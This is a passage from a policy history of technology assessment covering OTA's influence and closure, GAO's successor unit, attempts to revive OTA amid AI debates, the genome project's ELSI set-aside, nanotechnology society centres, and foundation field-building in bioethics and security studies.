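OTA's influence on Congress is clearest in the case of lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find out who was leaking secrets, and Congress asked OTA whether they worked. OTA found that a polygraph can register stress but cannot reliably show whether it comes from lying or some other anxiety. Congress suspended the expansion while it considered the evidence. A few years later it drew on the same findings when it barred most private employers from using polygraphs on their staff. Members who requested the study may already have disliked the policy, so it may have given them reasons rather than changed their minds, but the request, the findings and the decision came close together.

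Graves and Schuman, who were campaigning to revive the office, say that its study of the Social Security Administration's computer plans saved $368 million. That would have paid for OTA at its final budget for almost 17 years. Even if only 6% of the savings were due to the study, they would have covered the office's costs for a year.

They also credit OTA with helping to save at least $60 billion by raising doubts about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had set up in 1980 to make substitutes for imported oil. This claim is much weaker, because oil prices fell for most of the next six years and synthetic fuel would have looked like a bad investment whatever OTA had written.

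Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles shows the limits of the office's influence. In a 1984 paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to build policy on. Congress still spent billions of dollars a year on the programme, though less than Reagan requested, and the United States never built the shield he had described.

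Critics also complained that reports came too late. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that they too often arrived well after Congress had decided. This was likely because a Congress lasts only two years, and bills that have not passed by the end of it die. A committee that requested an 18-month study on the first day would have six months left to use the results, while one that waited until the seventh month would receive the report after its bill had died.

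OTA's staff tried to get round this by giving testimony, briefings and informal advice while a study was still under way. Graves and Schuman consider this help at least as important as the reports, though it is much harder to trace. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents called OTA very useful and none called it useless, but they could have found it useful without following its advice.

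Some OTA reports remained useful long after the bills that prompted them. When somebody posted anthrax to news organisations and senators in 2001, members of Congress turned to a report that OTA had published in 1993, before Congress closed the office. OTA's analysts had estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people.

### Why Congress closed it

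Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals". But he argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could do the same work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also thought that OTA did useful work, but expected that cutting it would make other cuts far easier.

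Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget to $15 million. Accounts of the House vote differ, but the final law did not include the transfer. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered the charge of duplication by saying that the General Accounting Office's auditors were not scientists and that the Research Service was busy with members' everyday questions. Grassley pointed out that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at the General Accounting Office. Later events mostly support them. The auditors did not publish a technology assessment until November 2002, and the Research Service never took on technology assessment. The National Academies did more at first. Congress usually requested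 about 22 reports from them per two-year term, but it requested 59 in 1997–98. By 2001–02 the number had returned to its usual level.

So nobody else was doing the same work, but Congress did not try very hard to replace the Office. Packard's supporters could take that as a sign that members had never much needed it. It could also mean that the Academies' studies were a poor substitute, since they took about 18 months on average, after contract negotiations that often took another six to nine months.

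Accusations of bias against OTA began in its first decade. Donald Lambro, a conservative journalist, complained in 1980 that its studies followed the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, an early chair of the board. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit missile defence. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the technical claims in Carter's paper. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later offered a simpler explanation than bias, saying that the technology would not have worked as claimed.

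The evenly split board did not entirely protect OTA from suspicion. Committee chairs made most of the requests, and Democrats held every chair in the House from OTA's creation until 1995. So even if the analysts were neutral, the majority party largely chose what they studied. Richard Sclove, who studies public participation in science, argued that no assessment can be fully objective, because somebody has to decide which effects count. Somebody still has to decide that when a report lists options without recommending one.

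The complaints about bias and slowness were reasonable, but critics had been making them for fifteen years, so they don't explain why Congress closed OTA when it did. Graves and Schuman mainly blame the politics of budget cutting. OTA was small and had few voters to defend it, and closing it showed that Congress was willing to cut its own spending.

### The auditors take over

The General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, began assessing technologies with a $500,000 trial. Its first assessment covered fingerprint, face and other recognition systems for border control. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year.

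In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO combined its scientists and engineers in a new unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reported 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers from the unit, and more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024 alone. In September 2025, GAO told Duffany that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. That is about six a year, still well short of OTA's output, but the explainers, such as one on AI agents published that same month, reach members much faster.

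The unit began with 49 people and had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *September 2022 Update* (2022) gives a planned staff of 165 for the following year. The unit also helps with ordinary audits, so these figures overstate the number of people doing technology assessment. Its staff held 32 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, so at most a quarter of them had one.

GAO as a whole has since been shrinking. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by 49%, and its head warned that this would force him to curtail the science work. The cut did not happen. GAO's request of $860 million for 2027 was 5.9% above what Congress had provided for 2026, but it would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than the agency had at the end of 2024.

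GAO has a strong reputation for accuracy, and committees already know how to work with it. But it has no board drawn equally from both parties to oversee its assessments, and the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, found that its reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's did. GAO's technology assessment unit gets its mandate from instructions attached to spending bills rather than from a law of its own. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from a commission that Congress set up, would make the unit permanent.

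### What European parliaments built instead

OTA inspired several European parliaments to set up their own offices, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, though none copied it exactly.

| Body | Who does the work | Typical product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTA, United States, until 1995 | Staff and contractors | Book-length report with options |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Britain | Small staff, with doctoral students on short fellowships | Briefing of about four pages |
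| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, Germany | A research institute under contract to parliament | Long report |
| Parliamentary office for scientific and technological choices, France | Members of both chambers, with staff support | Report with recommendations |
| Danish Board of Technology | Staff who convened panels of citizens | Citizens' statement, as well as expert reports |

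In France, members of parliament write the reports themselves, so at least one member knows what each report says. This leaves less distance between analysts and politicians than OTA tried to keep. Germany's parliament can draw on a research institute without employing its staff. Britain's office produces briefings short enough to read before a debate.

Denmark's board became known for consensus conferences, in which about fifteen ordinary citizens studied a technology, questioned experts and wrote down their conclusions. Sclove wanted a revived American office to do something similar, since OTA had mostly heard from organised groups. Some former OTA staff thought his criticism unfair because they had consulted widely, but randomly chosen citizens are likely to raise different questions from those a trade association would raise.

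Most of these offices have outlived OTA, although Denmark abolished its public board in the early 2010s and the organisation continues as a private foundation. Their survival does not show that they have more influence than OTA had, and their job is easier. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* cites the Congress scholar Kevin Kosar's point that civil servants develop much of the policy in parliamentary systems, while the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. Members of Congress therefore need more technical help of their own than most European legislators do.

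### Attempts at revival

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen OTA by appointing a board and providing money. It did something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how government works, which it also stopped funding in 1995 and revived in 2009 with $1.5 million.

Holt repeatedly tried to restore OTA's budget. The most successful attempt came in 2019, when a Democratic House voted $6 million to restart the office, but the final spending law left the money out. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended expanding GAO's unit. The Academy did not evaluate reopening OTA, partly because Congress had declined to reopen it for more than two decades.

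The Academy also worried about whether congressional staff had time to read and use more advice. Committees lost 38% of their staff between 1981 and 2015, and members' offices were spending more of their time answering constituents. The Academy proposed a congressional science adviser who would help committees hire specialists. The same biotechnology commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill to create such an office.

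Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has led the recent attempts to bring OTA back. His 2019 bill had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican. The 2022 version had 31, and the 2023 version had 11, even though ChatGPT had by then made AI a common topic of conversation. In May 2025, Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) again asked for $6 million, with the support of other House Democrats. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than a fifth of OTA's final budget.

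On 29 October 2026 Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte of California, introduced a new bill. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several provisions that address the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days. The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties' requests as far as possible, and publish an annual count. The office would coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid duplication. It could also bring in scientists and engineers for up to a year.

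AI is a prominent part of the case for the bill. The New Republic argues that members hear plenty about AI from companies, lobbyists and campaigners, nearly all of whom have something at stake, and need somebody to work out which claims are true. Senator Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963 about the advice Congress received on the government's scientific programmes. Government bodies that test AI systems, such as AI safety institutes, do not fully solve the problem, because they answer to the executive. But a revived office would have to work faster than the old one, because developers would probably replace the systems covered by an 18-month study of frontier AI before the analysts had finished it.

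The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* noted that the bill specified no funding and that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If it fails, Takano will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

His chances should be better then, mainly because of the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most of OTA's recent supporters are Democrats, and in 2019 the party controlled only the House. AI may have helped indirectly, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

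Democratic leaders have not decided how Congress should handle AI. Some members want a special committee, but incoming chairs of existing committees are lobbying against one in the House because it would take over part of their work. A revived OTA would threaten them less, since it could not write bills or hold hearings. It would still need an annual appropriation, and Congress ended the first office by refusing to fund it.

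## What happens when a research programme pays for study of its own effects?

A research programme can pay for analysis out of its own budget. This protects the analysts from the kind of vote that closed OTA, but it makes them depend on the people whose work they study. Molecular biologists began more simply, by assessing their own work.

### Asilomar

On 24 February 1975 about 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025) describes them in *Money and murder* as excited by ideas such as bacteria that make insulin, and terrified of creating a disease by accident. Researchers had already paused some experiments voluntarily. After four days, those at the meeting agreed to resume most of these experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good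 laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or restricted rooms, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately kept ethics off the agenda. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the co-chair Paul Berg as warning that if 150 scientists agreed there was a hazard and then suggested nothing, they would be "telling the government to do it for us". Biologists could answer questions about escaping bacteria, but they had no special authority on whether people should alter human genes. When many of the original leaders met again 25 years later, they agreed that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited the discussion to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its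 lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

The narrow agenda also left nobody responsible for the wider questions. NIH's recombinant DNA committee reviewed experiments and, from 1983, also considered gene therapy. But as the policy consultant Kathi Hanna (1995) points out in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, nobody had designed the committee to monitor how people would use genetic information.

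### A promise at a press conference

That information was about to become plentiful. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its first director at NIH was James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. When a reporter asked him about the project's social consequences at a press conference in October 1988, he promised to spend 3% to 5% of the budget on studying them. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, writes that Congress did not impose the idea, although people often think it did. The promise surprised the subcommittee that funded NIH as much as it surprised everyone else.

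Watson had created a set-aside, a fixed share of a research budget reserved for studying the social, ethical or legal effects of that research. The work became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. The Department of Energy, which shared the project, had no such plan until 1989, when it offered 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. Congress did not write a minimum of 5% into law for NIH until 1993.

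Watson's motives remain in dispute. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article on a later ethics programme, quotes him as saying, "It kept us from being attacked". The lawyer Lori Andrews, who later chaired the programme's advisers, reported a remark that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But Hanna's sources say he insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who was sceptical of the whole project, which suggests that he wanted more than protection from criticism.

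The table shows what NIH's genome institute spent on ELSI. The spending figures come from *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), except the 1990s total, which comes from an official review, ERPEG's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000). The early budgets come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget*.

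| Year | Spent on ELSI | Budget compared | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | $1.57 million | $59.5 million, all genome spending | 2.6% |
| 1990–99 | Over $58 million | $1,441 million, all genome spending | 4.0% |
| 2016 | $18.9 million | – | – |
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million, outside grants | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million, outside grants | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million, outside grants | 5.1% |
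| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million, outside grants | 5.3% |

The share for the 1990s is below 5% partly because the rate started at 3% and the institute applied it to research grants but not to its own laboratories. The Department of Energy spent another $18.2 million by 1999, or 2.8% of its genome budget. In recent years NIH has stayed just above the legal minimum, so the minimum has also served as a target.

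The programme's $22 million in 2020 matched OTA's 1995 budget in nominal terms but was worth about 40% less after inflation. OTA's staff answered questions from committees that had to vote on something, whereas no one in particular was waiting for the results of an ELSI grant.

### Who received the grants

Academics mostly decided what to study. They proposed projects, other academics reviewed them, and NIH funded the best. Hanna found that nearly $900,000 in the first round went to eight white men at universities or policy institutes, all specialists in genetics and ethics who had already published on their topics. By 1993 the programme had awarded $969,513 for a study of how genetic tests come into use, $518,097 for one on insurance and $206,104 for one on heredity in American popular culture.

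By 2000 the two agencies had supported more than 285 research and education projects. ERPEG found few investigators from economics, anthropology or moral philosophy, and very few from ethnic minorities. It partly blamed NIH's standard application form, which suits a clinical trial or survey much better than a legal or philosophical argument. Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the programme from 1990, recalls that NIH scientists found it quaint when scholars asked for money to write a book. ERPEG's members also complained that the agencies had no effective way to track what a grant had produced after it ended.

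The ELSI advisers missed the first big policy fight, which was over gene patents. In the early 1990s NIH sought patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and Watson resigned partly because of his quarrel with the head of NIH over this. The advisers had listed commercialisation as a topic, but according to Hanna they assumed that other staff were handling it. She found only one directly related grant, of $100,000, for a study of links between universities and industry. More than a decade later, a centre at Duke University did influential work on gene patents.

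Duke had one of the Centers of Excellence that NIH began funding in 2004 to combine research with training and policy work. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen count more than eleven of these centres by 2019, which together had produced hundreds of papers and books. In 2020 the ELSI programme spent about $4 million, or 18% of its money, on training. ELSI researchers also published in established medical journals such as *JAMA*, where doctors as well as ethicists could find their work.

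### Eighteen years to a law

The achievement supporters cite most often is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. ELSI grantees and advisers worked on the problem from the start. A workshop in January 1991 put discrimination by employers and insurers among the top four priorities for policy research. An ELSI task force on insurance then sent its recommendations to the White House group on health reform, chaired by Hillary Clinton. The group used them in a bill that failed.

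Parts of the idea survived the bill. A 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. ELSI researchers also helped persuade officials that disability law should protect people with worrying test results. A draft genetic privacy act funded by the Department of Energy influenced state legislatures, and a presidential order later protected federal employees. Academe Blog's *Bioethics and the Human Genome Project* (2014) also credits the advocacy of Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993.

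Dolan and colleagues list the 2008 Act among the programme's "concrete policy outcomes". That claim is a little strong, since patient groups and sympathetic members of Congress had campaigned for such a law for years, and nobody can say when they would have won without the research. The Act also departs from some of the advice. The insurance task force had urged policymakers to abandon the distinction between genetic and other medical information, which it said was becoming indefensible because most diseases have both genetic and non-genetic causes. Congress wrote a law that depends on that distinction and leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance. The programme's most plausible contribution was to have people, arguments and draft wording ready whenever politicians became interested.

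### The advisers fall out with the director

Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the advisers' plan for a book of essays on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned from the chair in February, saying the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and its statements. She also accused Collins of starting to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist its members had not chosen. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but said the group's autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought the split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for studying the consequences was absurd, and asked, "What about 50:50?" He also wanted the group to be independent.

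Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned a review. The reviewers concluded that no single body could handle such a broad mandate. They recommended a separate policy committee under the health secretary and a smaller group to advise on research. The remaining advisers resigned. Later groups mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme for many years, describe the review as part of routine planning. Dolan and colleagues consider two explanations, that Collins wanted to get rid of an awkward group and that the policy work simply moved to better-placed committees. Both could be true. The health secretary did appoint advisory committees on genetics, and evidence from one of them contributed to the Supreme Court's 2013 decision against gene patents. But the advisers had lost a dispute with the director over what they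 could publish, and their group ceased to exist soon afterwards. Short of a cancelled grant, this is about as clear a sign of capture as an outsider could see.

After a public outcry, NIH also withdrew a grant that reviewers had approved for a conference on genetics and crime. The money was later restored. Juengst argues that the national controversy showed how well peer review usually protected grantees.

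### Did anyone change the research?

Scientists changed their plans in a few cases. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw little problem, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI specialists pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the donor and their relatives could face discrimination. The agencies recruited more donors and wrote new rules on consent. Boyer and McEwen call this the first time the programme's ethicists contributed directly to the project's daily work, five years after it began.

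A dispute over stored tissue took longer to settle. Hospitals keep samples from old operations and tests, and researchers had assumed they could use them freely after removing the names. In 1995 a group that included ELSI grantees recommended that researchers usually go back and ask the donors. Many researchers objected to the cost and delay, but most now ask for permission for future research when they first collect a sample. A later ELSI study found that most donors were happy to let researchers reuse their tissue and mainly wanted to be asked.

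The most thorough case was the HapMap Project, which compared genetic variation between populations. ELSI researchers helped decide which populations to include and how to name them, and insisted that the scientists consult each community as well as each donor. This slowed the project and frustrated some geneticists. But an earlier project on human diversity had met accusations of biopiracy, so the scientists also had a practical reason to accept the delay.

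These examples come from people who ran the programme and had an interest in finding them, but they are specific. In each, ELSI researchers changed how scientists obtained consent, chose samples or described their results, but not whether a project went ahead.

### Nanotechnology copies the model

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, was the next large American programme to include social research. By 2003 its supporters had seen European consumers reject genetically modified food and wanted to avoid a similar reaction. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who hoped to build machines atom by atom, had also drawn attention to more extreme possibilities. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed that December, required agencies to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns, to combine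 this work with laboratory research where possible, and to seek the public's views. The concerns it lists include "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

The political theorist Langdon Winner had warned the House science committee that April not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He feared that a new profession would grow too comfortable with the scientists, and said that bioethicists rarely say no. Congress passed the law anyway, but the law did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for social research.

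In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave Arizona State University $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, each over five years, for centres on nanotechnology in society. Together the grants came to about $2.2 million a year, less than 0.2% of federal spending on nanotechnology. The foundation also paid for other social research, but the comparison with the genome project's 5% shows how much a fixed share can increase funding. The foundation renewed both grants in 2010.

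The Arizona centre worked by a method that David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed in 2002, called real-time technology assessment. It has four parts:

- studying how people responded to comparable technologies in the past;
- mapping who is doing what research, and where it seems to be heading;
- following public attitudes and press coverage, to give early warning of trouble;
- bringing scientists and members of the public together to discuss possible futures and the choices they raise.

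Analysts repeat these steps while the research is under way and report back to the researchers, so that laboratories can adjust before a product exists. OTA, by contrast, reported to legislators. The centre called its larger aim anticipatory governance, which means building a society's ability to steer a technology early by combining foresight, public engagement and work inside laboratories. Foresight here means preparing for several plausible futures without trying to predict one. Anticipatory governance tries to escape the Collingridge dilemma by making many small corrections early, while they are still easy to make.

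### A citizens' forum from start to finish

In March 2008 the Arizona centre and its partners held a National Citizens' Technology Forum on using nanotechnology, together with biotechnology and computing, to enhance human abilities. They adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. They recruited 74 people with varied backgrounds at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, and sent them a background paper of about sixty pages. The participants filled in a questionnaire on their opinions, then spent a weekend together at their site, learning about the subject and deciding what they wanted to know.

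Over the following weeks, people from all six sites met in text-based online sessions, where they compared concerns and questioned experts. They then returned to their own sites for a final weekend. Each group wrote a report in its own words, and everyone filled in the questionnaire again.

The groups broadly wanted public money to go to treating illness before enhancing healthy people. They doubted that existing regulators could cope, worried that only the rich would benefit, and asked for better public information. These were sensible conclusions, though a thoughtful official could have guessed most of them. The forum did show that people with no technical background could discuss a speculative technology at length without panicking or getting carried away. The process was impressive, but no agency had asked for the reports or had to answer them.

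The centre's work inside laboratories reached researchers more directly. Erik Fisher, a scholar in Arizona, developed a procedure in which a social scientist or philosopher visits a laboratory regularly for several months. At each decision, such as which chemical to use, the visitor asks what the researcher is deciding, what considerations matter, what the alternatives are and what might follow from each. Researchers sometimes chose a different material or improved a safety practice as a result. They seldom reconsidered the purpose of the research, and a student with a grant and a supervisor had little freedom to do so.

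### What a set-aside can and cannot buy

Critics say that set-asides give research legitimacy without changing it much, because the public relaxes once it sees that somebody is looking into the ethics. Thomas Murray, one of the ELSI advisers, warned in 1992 that officials might become less vigilant. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to apply for ELSI money because it wanted to protect its independence.

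Juengst answers that the grantees worked outside NIH, proposed their own projects for peer review and sometimes criticised the genome project. One historian used a grant to question the ideas behind genome research, and a sociologist studied how the project set its own priorities. A geneticist told Juengst that he had seen no other federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst also suggests looking for systematic differences of opinion between scholars with and without grants. That would be a fair test, but hard to run in a field where one programme pays for so much of the work.

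The funder's agenda is a bigger problem than dishonest grantees. An ELSI scholar could ask how to protect people from misuse of genetic tests, but Juengst concedes that the programme could not sponsor a debate on whether the genome project was worth $3 billion. He thinks others should fund that debate, which is reasonable only if they actually do so.

A set-aside also draws scholars away from subjects that have none. When someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the project would distort research in molecular biology, he replied that it was more likely to distort bioethics. Dolan and colleagues cite a recent argument that scholars, by concentrating on genetics and other new technologies, have neglected the ethical problems of ordinary health care, and that this has particularly harmed people of colour.

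Other critics think the scholars asked the wrong kind of question. Some scientists found early ELSI work too speculative, much as Nordmann later found nanoethics, though Boyer and McEwen note that some early projects on altering inherited genes, which once seemed fanciful, now inform the debate over gene editing. *Open Questions in the Ethics of Convergence* (2007), by contrast, criticises bioethics for becoming too narrow. In the 1960s theologians and scientists argued about what genetics might do to human nature, but by the 1990s bioethicists had divided the subject into small, precise problems such as privacy, which are easier to fund and finish, and some had forgotten how to ask the larger questions.

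The best argument for the set-aside is that it created a supply of researchers. Before 1990, Dolan and colleagues write, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. Ten years later, ERPEG could point to a community of researchers whom committees on consent, patents and discrimination could call on. A steady 5% also eases the shortage of mentors, because a professor who expects the money to continue can take on students.

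So a set-aside is useful for training analysts and improving how scientists conduct research, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether the research should happen. It also covers only research that the funder pays for. Celera, the company that raced the public genome project, had no such programme, and the DNA it sequenced came largely from its founder, Craig Venter. A set-aside for AI would have the same limit, because companies do most of the frontier research.

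### When the funding changed

The Department of Energy ended its ELSI programme after the first genome sequence was complete, but NIH's programme continued. By law, NIH's programme receives at least 5% of the genome institute's budget, and the institute kept growing. The 5% rule applies only to that institute, so it depends on the institute's survival. In 2025 the White House proposed merging NIH's 27 institutes and centres into eight, which would have ended the genome institute as a separate body, but Congress kept the institutes separate in its 2026 spending law.

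The National Science Foundation's support for the two nanotechnology centres ended in 2016, and neither continued in its old form. Some of their people and ideas continued elsewhere. Arizona State University opened a School for the Future of Innovation in Society in 2015, with Guston as its first director, and the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which he helped to found in 2014, is still published. The scholars applied their methods to newer subjects such as synthetic biology and AI, and few now describe themselves as nanotechnology specialists.

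European funders also changed the name for this work. The Netherlands reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics programme for it in 2001, and Norway later set aside 2% to 5% of its biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes. From 2013 the European Commission moved from separate ethical and social studies towards "responsible research and innovation", and asked scientists throughout its Horizon 2020 programme to consider society's needs. *Adapt or perish?* traces this shift. The programme that replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021 has no dedicated budget line for this work, and such funding is easier to cut when all scientists are expected to consider society's needs.

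In 2019 NIH renamed the committee that came out of the recombinant DNA debate, ended its review of individual gene therapy trials and gave it a broader brief on emerging biotechnology. In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference there, this time with ethics and security on the agenda. Civil society groups published an open statement questioning whether the meeting had any democratic authority to make recommendations.

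## When have foundations managed to build a new field of study?

A set-aside works only where a large research programme will share its budget, whereas foundations can pay for the study of any subject they like. Some have tried to create whole fields through field-building, which means deliberately spending on posts, courses, fellowships, meetings and journals so that a small area of study grows and lasts.

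Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky helped to run, looked into the history of efforts to build new fields around 2016, because it had begun to support research on the risks of advanced AI. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, its researcher Muehlhauser (2017) searched existing collections of philanthropic success stories and asked colleagues for suggestions, then picked cases that seemed to resemble AI risk research at the time and had useful published histories. He wrote up eight cases, which were bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberal economics, the American conservative legal movement, geriatric medicine, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

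He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories, but studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warns that his impressions of the fields other than bioethics are especially likely to be mistaken. His main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. This is encouraging for funders who have no new methods to try, although "often" is hard to interpret without a count of the attempts that failed.

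### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans generally left medical ethics to doctors. Heart transplants then raised new questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction from treating patients, so theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time.

Donors funded institutes where scholars could work on bioethics. In 1969 Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center with money from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The centre hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and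 55 graduate students within three years. People hired there wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and much of the Belmont Report, which still underlies American rules on research with human subjects.

Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly what the genome institute's ELSI programme spent in its first decade.

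Two independent histories, both quoted by Muehlhauser, give different reasons for the success of bioethics. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey thought it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. The historian Robert Baker gives more weight to the lack of authoritative guidance from the medical profession. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone, so organised medicine had no authoritative answer to give judges and legislators when they wanted one.

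Baker supports this by comparing the United States with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional societies had kept their authority over medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. This comparison is the closest thing to a control group in any of these cases, and it suggests that American donors achieved so much with their money partly because nobody else had claimed authority over medical ethics.

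Medical schools soon had a use for the bioethicists' writing. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Because there had been no market for a textbook before, teachers adopted the one the Georgetown scholars had just written. Ethics committees spread even faster in hospitals. A survey published in 1983 found them in 4.3% of larger hospitals, and by 1985 the reported share was 60%, though the two surveys may not have covered the same hospitals. A presidential commission had encouraged hospitals to form these committees and published a model law. Foundations did not pay for most of the courses and committees, but they had supported the people who were ready to provide them.

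### Lawyers, judges and geriatricians

Something similar happened when economists moved into American law schools. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for courses that taught economics to other law professors and later to federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also raised money for fellowships that put economists through law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows took academic jobs.

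In the second half of the 1980s, the Olin Foundation and other conservative donors gave at least $4.45 million to build up law and economics. After programmes opened at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, other law schools wanted their own, and eight more programmes opened with Olin's money between 1986 and 1989. The early scholars also had plenty of easy discoveries to make. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he had earned tenure by telling bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

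Few new subjects have these advantages. The lawyers could borrow a working method from an established discipline, and law schools already had permanent jobs to fill. Wealthy people may also be more willing to fund ideas that serve their interests, and Muehlhauser suspects this was the biggest reason neoliberal economics succeeded. Careful research on a technology's side effects is seldom profitable for anyone, so it may attract less of this funding.

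Changing an existing profession can cost far more. The John A. Hartford Foundation began concentrating on the medical care of old people in the early 1980s, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Besides training doctors and nurses, it worked with grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

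### Ford, MacArthur and nuclear weapons

The Ford and MacArthur foundations paid for the study of nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that the wartime generation of arms-control experts would retire without successors. Ford had lent RAND working capital in 1948, and now it turned to universities. In 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security. Harvard received $3 million, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. Harvard's new centre had 21 research fellows in its second year, and more than 400 people held fellowships there over the next quarter of a century.

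The MacArthur Foundation of Chicago joined in 1984. Kennette Benedict, who directed the programme from 1991 to 2005, recalls in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (written with Platz and Schlater) that few young people wanted to work on security after the Vietnam War. Jerome Wiesner, a MacArthur board member, hoped that graduate students would ask established scholars "rude questions". The foundation therefore paid for fellowships at leading universities, and for grants to journalists, activists and scholars elsewhere.

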